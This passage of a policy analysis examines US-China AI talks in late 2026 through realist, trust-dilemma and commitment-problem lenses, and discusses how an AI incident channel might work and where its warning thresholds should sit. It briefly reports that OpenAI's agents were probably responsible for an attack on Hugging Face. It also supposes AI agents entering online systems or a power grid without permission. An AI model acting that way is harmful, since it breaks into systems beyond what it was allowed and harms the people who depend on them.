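An offensive realist would expect great powers to accept talks that required them to give up nothing, while still competing for every advantage. The events of November 2026 fit that expectation rather well. The United States restricted China's computing power on the 16th and discussed guardrails on the 19th, and on the 20th Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. American officials say much the same about the relationship in general. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wasn't trying to strangle China but did "insist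 on a favorable balance of power", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Realism can also explain the dialogue, because even a state that cares only about power would want to learn about its rival. Former American officials quoted by Chow value the dialogue because it could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, and China can hope to learn the same about the United States.

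The theory explains the failures less well. If talking requires no concessions and yields information, the Geneva meeting should have produced at least a promise to meet again, the Trump administration had no reason to drop the subject in 2025, and it shouldn't matter who is president. But the dialogue stopped when Biden left, and it resumed under Trump, who had let it lapse, only after a new model changed what his officials believed about the danger. A realist could reply that talks that require so little of either side don't affect the balance of power, so their timing needs no explanation. That is a fair defence, but it also means the talks can't count as evidence for realism.

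Governments in a trust dilemma should look for steps that build confidence. A step does this only if a government that intended to race would be less willing to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50% chance that Washington would honour a pause, and that a sincere American government would take any of the steps below:

| How often an insincere government would take the step | Beijing's confidence after Washington takes it |
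|---|---|
| **Always** | 50% |
| **Half the time** | 67% |
| **A quarter of the time** | 80% |
| **One time in ten** | 91% |

An incident channel belongs near the top of this table, because even a government that planned to race would want one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched governments that were only moderately afraid of AI (with a C of 2) each needed about 79% confidence before a pause made sense. An incident channel can't give them that much confidence. An honest exchange of testing methods might do more, since each government would learn which dangers its rival's engineers can detect and which they miss. A government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to share that information.

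The chip rules may have destroyed more confidence than the channel created. Chinese officials who already suspected a trap must have seen the rules as confirmation. But the rules don't prove that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, because distrust of Beijing would be enough to explain them in a trust dilemma too.

The commitment problem best explains which items the two governments chose. A deal is easiest when neither side loses much if the other breaks it. If China fails to report an accident, the United States is no worse off than it was without a channel. The military understanding is riskier, because a state might discover only during a war that its rival had let machines take over. But each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war, so neither relies heavily on the other's promise. A limit on training would be the first item on which either side could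 gain something important by cheating.

### What the incident channel still needs

Agreeing to set up a channel was easy, but using it may be harder, because a government that reports an accident admits an embarrassing failure and reveals something about what its models can do. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

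Triolo also said that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they need technical staff to handle the messages. It isn't clear that the United States has met even the first condition, since the White House agreed only on voluntary measures with the companies in September. Companies can also be slow to understand their own accidents. OpenAI said it needed about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were probably responsible. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

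Specialists disagree about how serious an incident would have to be to require a warning. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have required a warning under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning of a dangerous model, but governments would have to admit to incidents more often.

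Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command and control, she thinks both leaders should hear about it quickly. The two will be hard to tell apart in the first hours of a crisis. A Chinese official who learns that American AI agents are inside a Chinese power grid has to decide whether to believe an American who says it was an accident, when a real attacker would say the same thing. The channel is therefore most useful if both sides have already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports to be true.

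### Have the talks reached their limit?

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, but he expects competition to stop it from going much further.

Sisson didn't expect major breakthroughs in November either, though she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. They and McGuire largely agree about what is possible now but differ over whether small steps lead to bigger ones, which can't be settled by a few months of talks.

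Shenzhen gave both views some support. The leaders added an understanding on military AI, but only verbally, and the chip rules showed how little the September agreements had restrained American competition. McGuire's view fits the record better so far. It could become outdated quickly, though, because the ceiling depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and those beliefs can change. The largest change in American policy since 2023 came from a single alarming model and took only a few weeks.

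Even agreed safety measures may move slowly. Chinese and American officers have been working on a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit. Disagreement within the US administration has slowed progress, although officers met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai on 18–20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The Korea Times describes these contacts as steadily growing. The two armed forces have decades of experience with such incidents and are still struggling to finish the memorandum. Rules for AI accidents could easily take longer, because there are no agreed definitions of them yet.

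Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires less than a month later.
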